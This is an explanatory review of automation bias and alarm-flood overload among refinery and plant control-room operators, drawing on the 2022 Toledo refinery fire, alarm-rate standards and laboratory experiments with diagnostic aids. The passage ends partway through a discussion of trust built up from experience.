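# Automation bias and cognitive overload among plant operators who work with AI

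## What plant operators do, and how alarms and AI advice reach them

Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and electricity grids run mostly under automatic control, while a few operators watch over them from a control room. Operators can follow automated advice that is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. They can also face so many signals at once that they miss an important one, which is cognitive overload. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both problems, because it is usually added to a control room to relieve overload but also gives operators more advice to follow.

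The board operator has the central role, monitoring and controlling the plant from screens, while outside operators work at the equipment itself. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes one such crew in detail, at an Ohio refinery where a fire killed two workers in September 2022. Operators there worked 12-hour shifts. A single board operator normally looked after six parts of the refinery: the crude oil unit, the vacuum unit, the naphtha hydrotreater, two gas plants and a flare. A refinery coordinator ran the control room, and three outside operators covered the crude unit and its surroundings under their own supervisor. Operators also rotated through several jobs, so none of them worked only at the board. The U.S. workplace safety regulator later warned BP, which ran the refinery, that such rotation can reduce an operator's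 knowledge of the unit.

### One disturbance, step by step

A drum in that refinery collects fuel gas from several units and feeds it to furnaces and boilers. It should hold almost no liquid, because liquid that reaches a furnace can put out a burner and create an explosion hazard. Two instruments measure the liquid level in the drum, one by radar and the other by pressure difference. Suppose the level starts to rise.

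The control system can raise an alarm when a reading passes a limit that engineers set beforehand. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's guide to the industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, a signal counts as an alarm only if it can be heard or seen, is meant for the operator (and not, say, for a maintenance technician), indicates that something is wrong, and requires a timely response. A notice that a valve has closed in normal operation is not an alarm.

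Under the practice of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes ISA-18.2, a plant assigns each alarm a priority according to its own written "alarm philosophy". The priority on the screen therefore usually reflects what engineers expected when they set it, which may differ from current conditions in the plant. The practice covers alarms from the ordinary control system, from fire and gas detection, and from the separate safety systems that can shut equipment down, all of which reach the board operator.

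The operator first acknowledges the alarm, usually with a click. Under the OPC Foundation's *Terms and definitions*, part of an industrial data standard, this only confirms that the operator has recognised the alarm. The alarm stays active as long as the level stays high. A busy operator can acknowledge a whole screen of alarms without working out what any of them means.

The operator then looks for the cause by opening a display with the trends for the drum and the equipment upstream. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several ways for liquid to get into fuel gas: vapour condenses in cold pipes, gas moving too fast through a tower carries droplets along, or a faulty level controller lets a tower overflow. All three trigger the same alarm, but the right response depends on the cause.

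A procedure, on paper or on screen, should set out what to do next. *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) reports complaints from investigations of major incidents that procedures did not fit the actual situation, were too numerous, were poorly laid out, or contradicted one another. The Toledo refinery had no written procedure at all for a high liquid level in this drum.

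Finally the operator acts, for example by closing a valve to stop the liquid at its source, and radios an outside operator to check the sight glass on the drum and drain it by hand. This last step depends on people who are not looking at the screens. On the evening of the fire, the board operator radioed an instruction to drain the drum. An outside operator and a trainee, who were brothers, were draining it as fast as they could when they opened the pressurised vessel and released naphtha, a light and flammable fraction of crude oil, onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both.

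### Where advice enters the chain

A decision aid is any system, with or without machine learning, that shows the operator what is wrong, what will happen or what to do. An aid could forecast that the drum's level will pass its limit in ten minutes (a predicted alarm), identify the overflowing tower as the probable cause (a diagnosis), or recommend closing a particular valve. With the assistants that vendors have released since 2025, the operator can also type a question and get an answer in ordinary language.

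Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a way of sorting such systems that much later work has taken over. They divided the work that automation can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Applied to the drum, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What the system does | What remains for the board operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Reads the level and brings up the trend | Working out the cause, choosing, acting |
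| Analysing it | Predicts the alarm, or names the overflowing tower | Choosing and acting |
| Choosing an action | Recommends closing a valve | Accepting or rejecting the advice, then acting |
| Acting | Closes the valve | Noticing if it was the wrong valve |

An assistant that answers in ordinary language can fit different rows of this table, depending on what the operator asks. An operator might use it to gather information, such as last night's level readings, or hand over the choice by asking it what to do. The two requests look much alike on the screen.

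PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, ranks automation by level of authority, using a revised eight-step version of a scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At the lowest step, the human does everything except the machine's actual operation. At step 3 the computer suggests options, and at step 4 it also proposes one of them. At step 5 it picks an action and performs it if the human approves; at step 6 it performs it unless the human objects. By step 8 it does everything alone. The difference between steps 5 and 6 matters when an operator is too busy to answer, because the computer then waits at step 5 but acts at step 6.

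The degree of automation is how much of the work the system does, taking stage and level together. According to a set of slides that NASA hosts, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails. Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that automation of this kind also changes what the human does and can add new coordination work. The right-hand column of the table shows an example, in which the operator has to judge a choice of valve instead of making it.

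As of 2023, plant operators got little AI advice. Amazu and colleagues wrote that year that few AI-based aids were in real use, because of their opacity, and that most applications in safety-critical work remained in simulated environments. Their own survey of process plants had drawn four responses by then. The respondents ranked AI support last of five things that help operators and keep a plant safe, behind procedures, displays and alarms, training, and the structure of the work. Four responses are too few to represent the industry, and they predate the current assistants.

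### Names for the ways it goes wrong

Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. Suppose an aid reports that the radar gauge on the drum has failed and that the drum is really empty. An operator who accepts this without checking the pressure gauge shows automation bias, even if the aid is right. If the aid is wrong, and the operator keeps the furnaces running on its advice while the pressure gauge shows a full drum, the operator has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice when correct information was available.

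An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people, may have involved one. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005), published a few months later, quoted the lead federal investigator as saying that several alarms that should have warned the operators did not go off. His statement does not establish that the operators took the silence to mean that all was well, and one alarm, for a high level in a tower, did sound about ten hours before the explosion.

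Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a board operator is complacent if they glance at an automatic level controller only twice a shift although it has stuck three times this month. Researchers do not fully agree on the term. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements common to most definitions: a human monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm, and performance then fails. The last element makes the definition circular, because complacency cannot easily explain a failure that is part of its definition. Other researchers avoid this problem by comparing the operator's checking with an optimal rate, but someone must then work out that rate.

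In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both problems through an aid's first failure after a run of correct performance. They treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency.

Disuse is the opposite error, in which an operator ignores or switches off an aid that would have helped. For example, an operator might mute a leak detector after a week of false warnings, so no alarm sounds when a pipe cracks the next day.

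Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and time a task takes up, and overload is demand beyond that limit. At Toledo, one board operator normally handled the six units. On the evening of the fire, two people shared the consoles for those units, one of whom had come in after a call for help. They still faced an alarm flood, usually defined as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator.

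Situation awareness is knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. After a leak that morning, a tower upstream of the drum was running on vapour only. An operator with situation awareness would have known this and foreseen that opening a certain valve would send liquid into the tower and on towards the drum. A board operator opened the valve. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the night-shift board operators might have identified the overflow and stopped it if they had been less overloaded with alarms.

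### Measuring workload and awareness

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The questionnaire is cheap to use, and its scores are easy to compare across studies. But people fill it in from memory, and one score for a whole session cannot show when someone lost track of what was happening.

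Awareness is harder to measure, though there are more ways to do it. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) contains records from a simulated formaldehyde plant that cover most of these methods. Besides NASA-TLX, Amazu and colleagues used SART, a questionnaire on which participants rate their own awareness, but a person who has lost track of the plant may not know it. They also used SPAM, a method in which the experimenter asks about the plant during the task (for example, whether the pressure is rising) while the screens stay visible. A quick, correct answer suggests that the participant knew the answer or knew where to look. However, answering the question adds work, and the question can draw attention to something the participant had forgotten.

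The same records include eye tracking and EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Eye tracking has been useful for studying complacency. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which the operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated part of the screen. But eye tracking has limits, because people can evidently look at something without attending to it. When other experimenters moved the automated task to the middle of the screen, complacency persisted.

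The control system also logs alarms, valve movements and operator actions. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such behavioural data predict a correct response to an alarm, compared with data from wearable devices. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues) reports 95.8% accuracy in predicting how a participant would perform in a plant upset, using a hidden Markov model of process and interaction logs. This statistical method infers an unseen state from a series of visible events. Logs are the most practical measure for a real shift because nobody has to wear an electrode cap. But they record only what operators do, so an operator who understands the upset can leave the same log as one who clicks on whatever the aid recommends, and that difference is important when the control room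 uses AI advice.

### The conflict

The natural remedy for overload is to hand some of the work to a system. But if an aid diagnoses fifty upsets correctly, the operator has less reason to repeat each diagnosis, and every one skipped is a missed chance to practise. When the fifty-first diagnosis is wrong, the operator is less inclined and less able to check it. The decline in checking is a familiar finding. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* states that automation usually reduces workload and that monitoring often declines along with it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that decision support improved performance and lowered workload, with a possible loss of situation awareness as operators come to depend on the guidance.

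People who study control rooms disagree about which danger deserves more worry. Some see overload as the main pattern in past accidents, with the information operators needed available but buried among hundreds of alarms. Others worry more about over-trust, because the better an aid becomes, the less anyone checks it and the less ready they are for its rare mistakes. Others argue that operators ignore alerts for good reason, and that lower compliance (acting when an alert sounds) is a sensible adjustment where most alerts have proved false. Still others doubt that laboratory findings on these questions apply to trained crews, who know their plant and have colleagues beside them to catch mistakes.

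## The case that overload is the greater danger

Accident investigators and alarm engineers tend to hold that operators fail because they receive more information than a person can process. On this view, the operator is competent and attentive, and over-trust plays little part. The Toledo refinery fire of September 2022 is a well-documented case of overload because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted the alarms in ten-minute blocks. The alarms came from a conventional control system, and no AI was involved.

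### Twelve hours of alarms at Toledo

Early in the morning, an emergency relief valve in the naphtha hydrotreater started to open and close rapidly. Naphtha leaked, and the crew shut down the unit and then others. From about 7:00 a.m. until the fire at 6:46 p.m., the console that covered the crude unit, the gas plants, the fuel gas drum and other equipment received at least 10 alarms in every 10-minute period except two, which had five and three. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the control system recorded 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds.

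The night shift took over at about 4:50 p.m., and at 4:56 the blend of crude oils feeding the crude tower changed. Large, fast changes of this kind can badly upset a tower, and by about 5:30 the tower was unstable. Naphtha began to overfill a drum that collects liquid from the top of the tower. At 5:41 a board operator opened a valve to send the excess to a gas plant, where the naphtha filled a second tower and flowed on, still liquid, towards the fuel gas drum. This sequence is easier to follow in hindsight than it was at the console, where at least 48 alarms arrived every 10 minutes from the time the valve opened. Over the whole night shift, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms every 10 minutes.

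As the second tower filled, a board operator shelved its two high-level alarms. Shelving takes an alarm off the active list for a set time (at most 12 hours at Toledo) so that it does not keep sounding for a known problem. This is an ordinary way to cope with a flood of alarms, but here it meant that the list no longer showed the high level in the overflowing tower.

At 6:10 p.m. the high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded, colour-coded as high priority. The board operators did not radio the outside operators until 6:17, just after another alarm sounded for an even higher level. In that time the console received 55 alarms. One board operator later told the Board that he remembered "feeling very overwhelmed", with almost everything in manual control and alarms still coming in.

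Industry guidance allows an operator about one alarm a minute. The 55 alarms came in from 6:10 through 6:17, which is eight clock minutes, so one operator working at that pace would have handled 8 and left 47. Two people were sharing the consoles that evening, and together they would have handled 16.

The two brothers who died in a 2022 refinery fire may have believed that the drum they opened held a solution of amine and water, according to a CSB press release, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). More than 23,000 pounds of naphtha escaped, and the day's events cost the refinery about $597 million in damage and lost use.

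The seven-minute delay probably mattered less than the failure to work out where the liquid was coming from. An earlier radio call would have sent people to the drum sooner, but closing the valve to the gas plant would have stopped the flow. That valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m., 18 minutes after the fire started. The most frequent alarm between 5:30 and 6:45 was a strong clue to the source, because it was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

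The flood was one of several causes, so overload alone may not explain why the operators missed the source of the overflow. The refinery had no display comparing what went into a unit with what came out, which could have shown the source. A flow meter was out of range and had misled the day-shift board operator. Board operators often qualified on the crude unit with little or no experience of upsets, and the unit had no simulator. In 2019 the same valve had sent naphtha into the same drum, and the company had not effectively told its board operators about it. Someone with a quiet console and none of this knowledge might also have missed the source. The Board writes only that the operators were "potentially" too overwhelmed to work out the source in time. Still, an operator who has never heard of the 2019 incident has to reason out the answer, which takes longer than remembering it, and the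 flood left very little time to do so.

The crew could also have reduced the alarm flood at its source by shutting the crude unit down or circulating its contents without producing anything. Either step would probably have let them catch up with the alarms. The Board recommended that the refinery's new owner give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and train them to use it during an alarm flood.

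### What a flood does to attention

Control rooms traditionally show alarms in a list sorted by time. During an alarm flood, entries move down the list and off the page faster than a typical operator can read them, according to Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. To finish reading a line, the operator has to follow it down the screen. High-priority alarms scroll away with the rest, and paging back to find them takes attention from the displays needed to run the plant. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) also argue, in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, that these lists do not fully support operators during plant upsets.

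The quickest way to deal with a long alarm list is to acknowledge alarms without reading them. At Toledo's peak of 281 alarms in 10 minutes, operators had about two seconds for each, barely enough to read the line, let alone open a trend and think about it. An acknowledged alarm stands out less than the new ones arriving above it, even though nobody has dealt with it.

Attention also narrows under overload. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017), an article on human error in alarm response, defines "attention tunneling" as concentrating so much on one area that alarms from another go unheeded. That would fit Toledo, where the crude tower was in obvious trouble while the overflow was in the gas plant. An alarm log cannot confirm this, though, because it does not record where anyone was looking.

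Third, overload hides the original cause of a problem among its consequences. One fault can set off alarms on everything downstream, and a list sorted by time puts the later alarms on top. An operator who starts at the top will treat the consequences while the alarm for the cause moves down the list. Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. the Toledo console received 765 alarms from 203 different alarm points, and six of those points produced 47% of them. But the alarm that hinted at the source was also the most frequent, so it is unlikely to have scrolled out of sight for long. The Board suggests that the operators may have been too overwhelmed to understand why it kept sounding. Repetition may even have made it seem like another nuisance alarm.

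When alarms come fast enough, operators may stop using the alarm list and work from trends, radio calls and their own understanding of the plant. This can be sensible if the list has become unreadable, but then nobody reads an alarm for a new problem elsewhere, such as liquid in a fuel gas drum.

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. separately varied how fast alarms arrived and what share of them mattered, which usually change together in an alarm flood. People had to detect target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total, with alarm information appearing every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. Detection depended on the speed but not on the share of targets. The slowest rate, one every 8 seconds, is close to the rate at Toledo between 6:10 and 6:17 p.m. The result suggests that pace is a problem apart from the proportion of irrelevant alarms, though irrelevant alarms may also make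 operators less willing to respond. Stanton et al. caution that process operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms in real time, which weakens the comparison with a real control room.

### Where the limit of ten comes from

The modern limits on alarm rates go back to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, which injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), set up by the owners and operators of industrial plants, published a guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. The table takes the 1999 limits from Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* and uses the wording that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes for higher rates.

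| Plant condition | Alarms in 10 minutes, one operator | EEMUA's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady running | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Steady running | 2 | Manageable |
| Steady running | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| After an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| After an upset | 20 to 100 | "Hard to cope with" |
| After an upset | More than 100 | "Definitely excessive"; the operator will very likely stop using the system |

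ISA-18.2 uses similar values. The night-shift rates at Toledo, from 24 to 281, all fall in the last two rows. Splitting the alarms evenly between two people would still have given each 12 to 140.

Many plants exceed these limits at times. A study of 37 consoles by the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group, found an average of 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes in normal operation, more than twice EEMUA's goal. In a Health and Safety Executive study, the average was five, and the monthly peaks for 95% of the consoles averaged between 31 and 50.

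ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that 1% of a month is 7.2 hours. A plant could have a single seven-hour flood every month, all of it on one operator's shift, and still meet the target.

Toledo's figures support the objection. The console was in flood for 0.18% of the time in January 2022 and 0.30% in February. On the day before the fire the figure was 0.69%, with between nine and ten alarms an hour. None of those figures would have worried a manager. The summer figures were much worse, at 13% in July, but the refinery was starting up after a long outage. On the day of the fire, 69% of ten-minute periods were in flood, which would have broken the monthly target by itself. The decisive part, from 5:30 p.m. to the fire, lasted about an hour and a quarter, less than a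 fifth of the flood time the target allows in a month.

A recent article in the trade publication BIC Magazine makes the same point about plants in general: normal alarm metrics can look acceptable at a plant that overwhelms its operator during an upset. Angela Summers, president of a process safety company, adds in the article that many plants count the operator's response as a safeguard without checking that a person could detect the problem, understand it and act in time. Toledo had counted on such a response to the drum alarm.

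The Board asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods to the standard, covering the number of floods, how long each lasts, how many alarms it contains and its peak alarm rate. At a minimum, it wanted the standard to set a peak rate above which a plant would have to improve its alarms. The ASM Consortium already has such a threshold, 50 alarms in 10 minutes, and the Toledo console exceeded it for four hours that day.

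ISA has apparently not yet published a revision. In December 2022, before the Board's request, ISA announced that its committee was starting a third version of the standard. In May 2025, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the Board accepted ISA's plan and timetable but kept the recommendation open. ISA's online list of new publications runs into 2026 and includes a 2024 technical report on basic alarm design, but no new edition of ISA-18.2. The American National Standards Institute's web store labels ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) "Historical" but lists no later edition.

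The refinery acted faster. Its new owner added EEMUA's limits for upsets to its alarm rules, began to analyse alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and now reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. The CSB closed that recommendation in December 2024, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the refinery.

### Testing the limit on people

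Accident reports cannot easily show that the alarms themselves cause errors. A severe upset sets off more alarms and is also harder to understand, so alarm floods and mistakes would occur together even if the alarms did no harm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the high alarm rate at Toledo as a sign of continuing abnormal situations. The reports are also a biased sample, because investigators study the floods that ended in disaster. If monthly peaks above 30 are normal, crews must get through many floods safely. An experiment can avoid both problems by changing only the alarm rate.

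Reising, Downs and Bayn made the first check on the limit of ten in 2004 for the ASM Consortium, after engineers had questioned EEMUA's figure for upsets. According to *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), they ran two modelling analyses, and both suggested that ten alarms in 10 minutes was a very reasonable guideline given the limits of human cognition. This is some support, but it comes from models rather than an experiment, and the results depend on assumptions about what operators do with an alarm.

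The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, then sponsored a study at Louisiana State University (LSU) to find out whether the accepted limits on alarm rates were correct. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, Uhack (2010) had 39 volunteers, all engineering and construction management students, handle alarms on a liquid pipeline simulator. Each completed ten scenarios, five with alarms listed by time and five with alarms grouped by priority. The rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes.

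The alarm rate made no difference to response time up to 10 alarms. At 20, performance fell severely, though less so when the display grouped alarms by priority. Nobody tested a rate between 10 and 20, so the students' limit could lie anywhere in that gap. The journal version, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute. That is a reasonable safety margin, but the data would fit a limit of 15 about as well.

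In the second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) recruited 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators and ran the simulation for an hour at a time, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in 10 minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms. The type of display made no significant difference this time, although the averages were slightly better with grouping. However, the operators faced the highest rate only on the grouped display, so it is unknown how they would have coped with 30 alarms on the ordinary time-sorted list.

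David Strobhar, an engineer closely involved with the sponsor, and Craig Harvey, an LSU professor, report in Chemical Processing that the professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where a queue began to form. We would expect a queue at 30 alarms in 10 minutes, because a new one arrives every 20 seconds. A person who needs 26 seconds for each finishes about 23 and falls seven further behind every 10 minutes. The operators spent less time on low-priority alarms to leave enough for the high- and medium-priority ones.

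The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. At 10 alarms in 10 minutes the two groups performed about the same, and at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA limits are conservative. They acknowledge the main weakness, that the participants had no work except alarms. A board operator also adjusts the process, answers the radio and talks to colleagues, so the realistic limit must be lower than the simulator limit, by an amount these studies did not measure.

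The professionals also had an easier mix of alarms. Only 5% of theirs were high priority, as EEMUA and ISA suggest, whereas the students had equal numbers of high, medium and low. So a professional facing 30 alarms in 10 minutes saw one or two high-priority alarms, while a student facing 10 in the same time saw about three. A real upset in which many alarms are urgent could overwhelm trained operators at fewer than 30 alarms in 10 minutes.

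The experiments support 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a cautious design target, but not the ASM Consortium's stronger claim, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, that people can analyse and react to at most about that many. Trained operators handled 25 when they had nothing else to do. The studies measured how quickly and accurately people dealt with individual alarms, but the Toledo operators had to connect alarms from different units to find one open valve. A person could answer alarms promptly for an hour without doing that. Professionals on the pipeline simulator kept their times down by setting aside low-priority alarms, which could make this kind of diagnosis harder if one of those alarms contains the clue.

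The alarm rate at Toledo was so far above the limit that the limit's exact value hardly matters there. At the professionals' pace of 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, one person could have handled between 18 and 25 of the 55 alarms that arrived from 6:10 through 6:17 p.m., and two people between 36 and 50. Many of the alarms that evening were repeats, which take less time than new ones, and the Board thinks that standard techniques for suppressing repeats would have made the flood more manageable. But even if each of the 203 alarm points active between 5:30 and 6:45 had sounded only once, the rate would have been 27 in 10 minutes. That is between the 25 that the LSU operators, who were not also running a refinery, could keep up with and the 30 at which they fell behind.

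## The case that over-trust is the greater danger

Researchers who worry more about over-trust usually picture a control room where the automation has worked well for months and the operator has little to do. They argue that people stop checking such a system and lose the skills to take over from it. This argument is much older than AI assistants. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants.

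### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include some of the hardest work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault and stabilising the plant by hand. The automation takes over the easy work, which used to keep operators in practice.

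When experienced operators move a process to a new setting by hand, they make few adjustments and the process gets there smoothly, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the automation may perform like a beginner when they take over. If the process then starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

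Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Even skilled operators need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a process manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

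Watching the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance which suggest that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm system can monitor the automation instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than operators do, the operators have no good way to tell which decisions to reject.

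Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and some of her examples suggest that operators trust automation too little. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge gave good reasons why operators might be unable to catch an automation error, but she did not show that they stop trying to catch errors.

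### The first experiments on automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. They studied it in simulated flight, with aids that did not use machine learning. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red.

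Half of the participants also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for people without it. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. Participants with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The group without the aid has no comparable figure because it received no advice to follow.

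Over all 100 events, however, people gave more correct responses with the aid (88.7) than without it (83.7). A participant who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The actual participants caught between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but made about five of their own on events that the aid had right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people in a simulated flight task did better without an aid than with one. In the NASA report's figures, that is true only for the events on which the aid failed.

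"Over-trust" does not describe these students very well, because they underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed it against gauges they knew to be accurate. They estimated that it was about 82% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But they were asked about this after the session, so their answers may partly have been a way of explaining their behavior.

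Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The second person in a pair was supposed to help with the monitoring while solving multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must check each one. Participants who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. However, they missed just as many unannounced events.

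Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs they would have expected but that had not been there.

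### A diagnostic aid in a simulated process

Participants in Skitka's task could check the aid with one glance at a gauge or the map. Diagnosing a fault in a plant usually takes several readings, and a laboratory simulation called AutoCAMS is closer to that kind of work. It simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults can occur, including a blocked valve, a leak and a defective sensor.

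When an alarm lights up, the participant has to find the fault and order the right repair. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or trend graph shows its reading for 10 seconds. The repair takes a minute, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. A wrong repair order leaves the alarm on. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. The aid shows a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on.

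Because each fault has known symptoms, researchers can work out which readings a person needs to verify a diagnosis. Most faults require two to four. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured complacency as the share of these readings that a participant failed to open before accepting the aid's diagnosis. By this measure, a participant can be complacent even when the aid is right.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Those participants had generally been accepting diagnoses without checking them properly. Few people who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less than those who had.

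In another 2008 study, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Results on the same kind of task are so far apart that it would be unwise to apply any single laboratory rate to a plant.

### Does it matter how much the aid does?

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people check less when the aid does more of the work. They trained 56 engineering students, none of whom had used the simulation before, and divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the right actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the student approved. The experimenters told the three groups with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

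The aid was right about 18 faults in a row, over two hours of work, and then wrong about the next one.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out after approval | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

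Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. Although the students also had the two side tasks, they faced only one fault, so people can evidently follow bad advice without anything like an alarm flood.

The researchers had expected the most automated of the three aids to cause the most errors, but the differences between the aids were not significant. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Students with the most automated aid did accept diagnoses faster, and when a fault was hard to verify, they more often skipped the last step, which was to intervene in the system and see how it responded.

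Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review are no more consistent. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended an action. Lorenz and others (2002) used an earlier version of AutoCAMS and found the reverse. People checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they stopped it, perhaps because it also gave them a fixed time in which to object.

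The same experiment gives limited support to Bainbridge's worry about skills. At the end, everyone had to work without an aid. Students who had used one could still diagnose faults as well as before. But those whose aid had also carried out the actions were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved. A few hours is a very short time to lose a skill, and Manzey and colleagues think the loss could be larger in real workplaces.

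### Does trust build up with experience?

If a run of correct advice leads people to stop checking, a longer run should lead to more errors. Manzey and colleagues tested this on another 88 engineering students, all using the most automated version of the aid. Half saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and half saw 20. In each half, 22 students had also seen the aid fail once at the start. The table gives the number in each group of 22 who followed the final wrong diagnosis.

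| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

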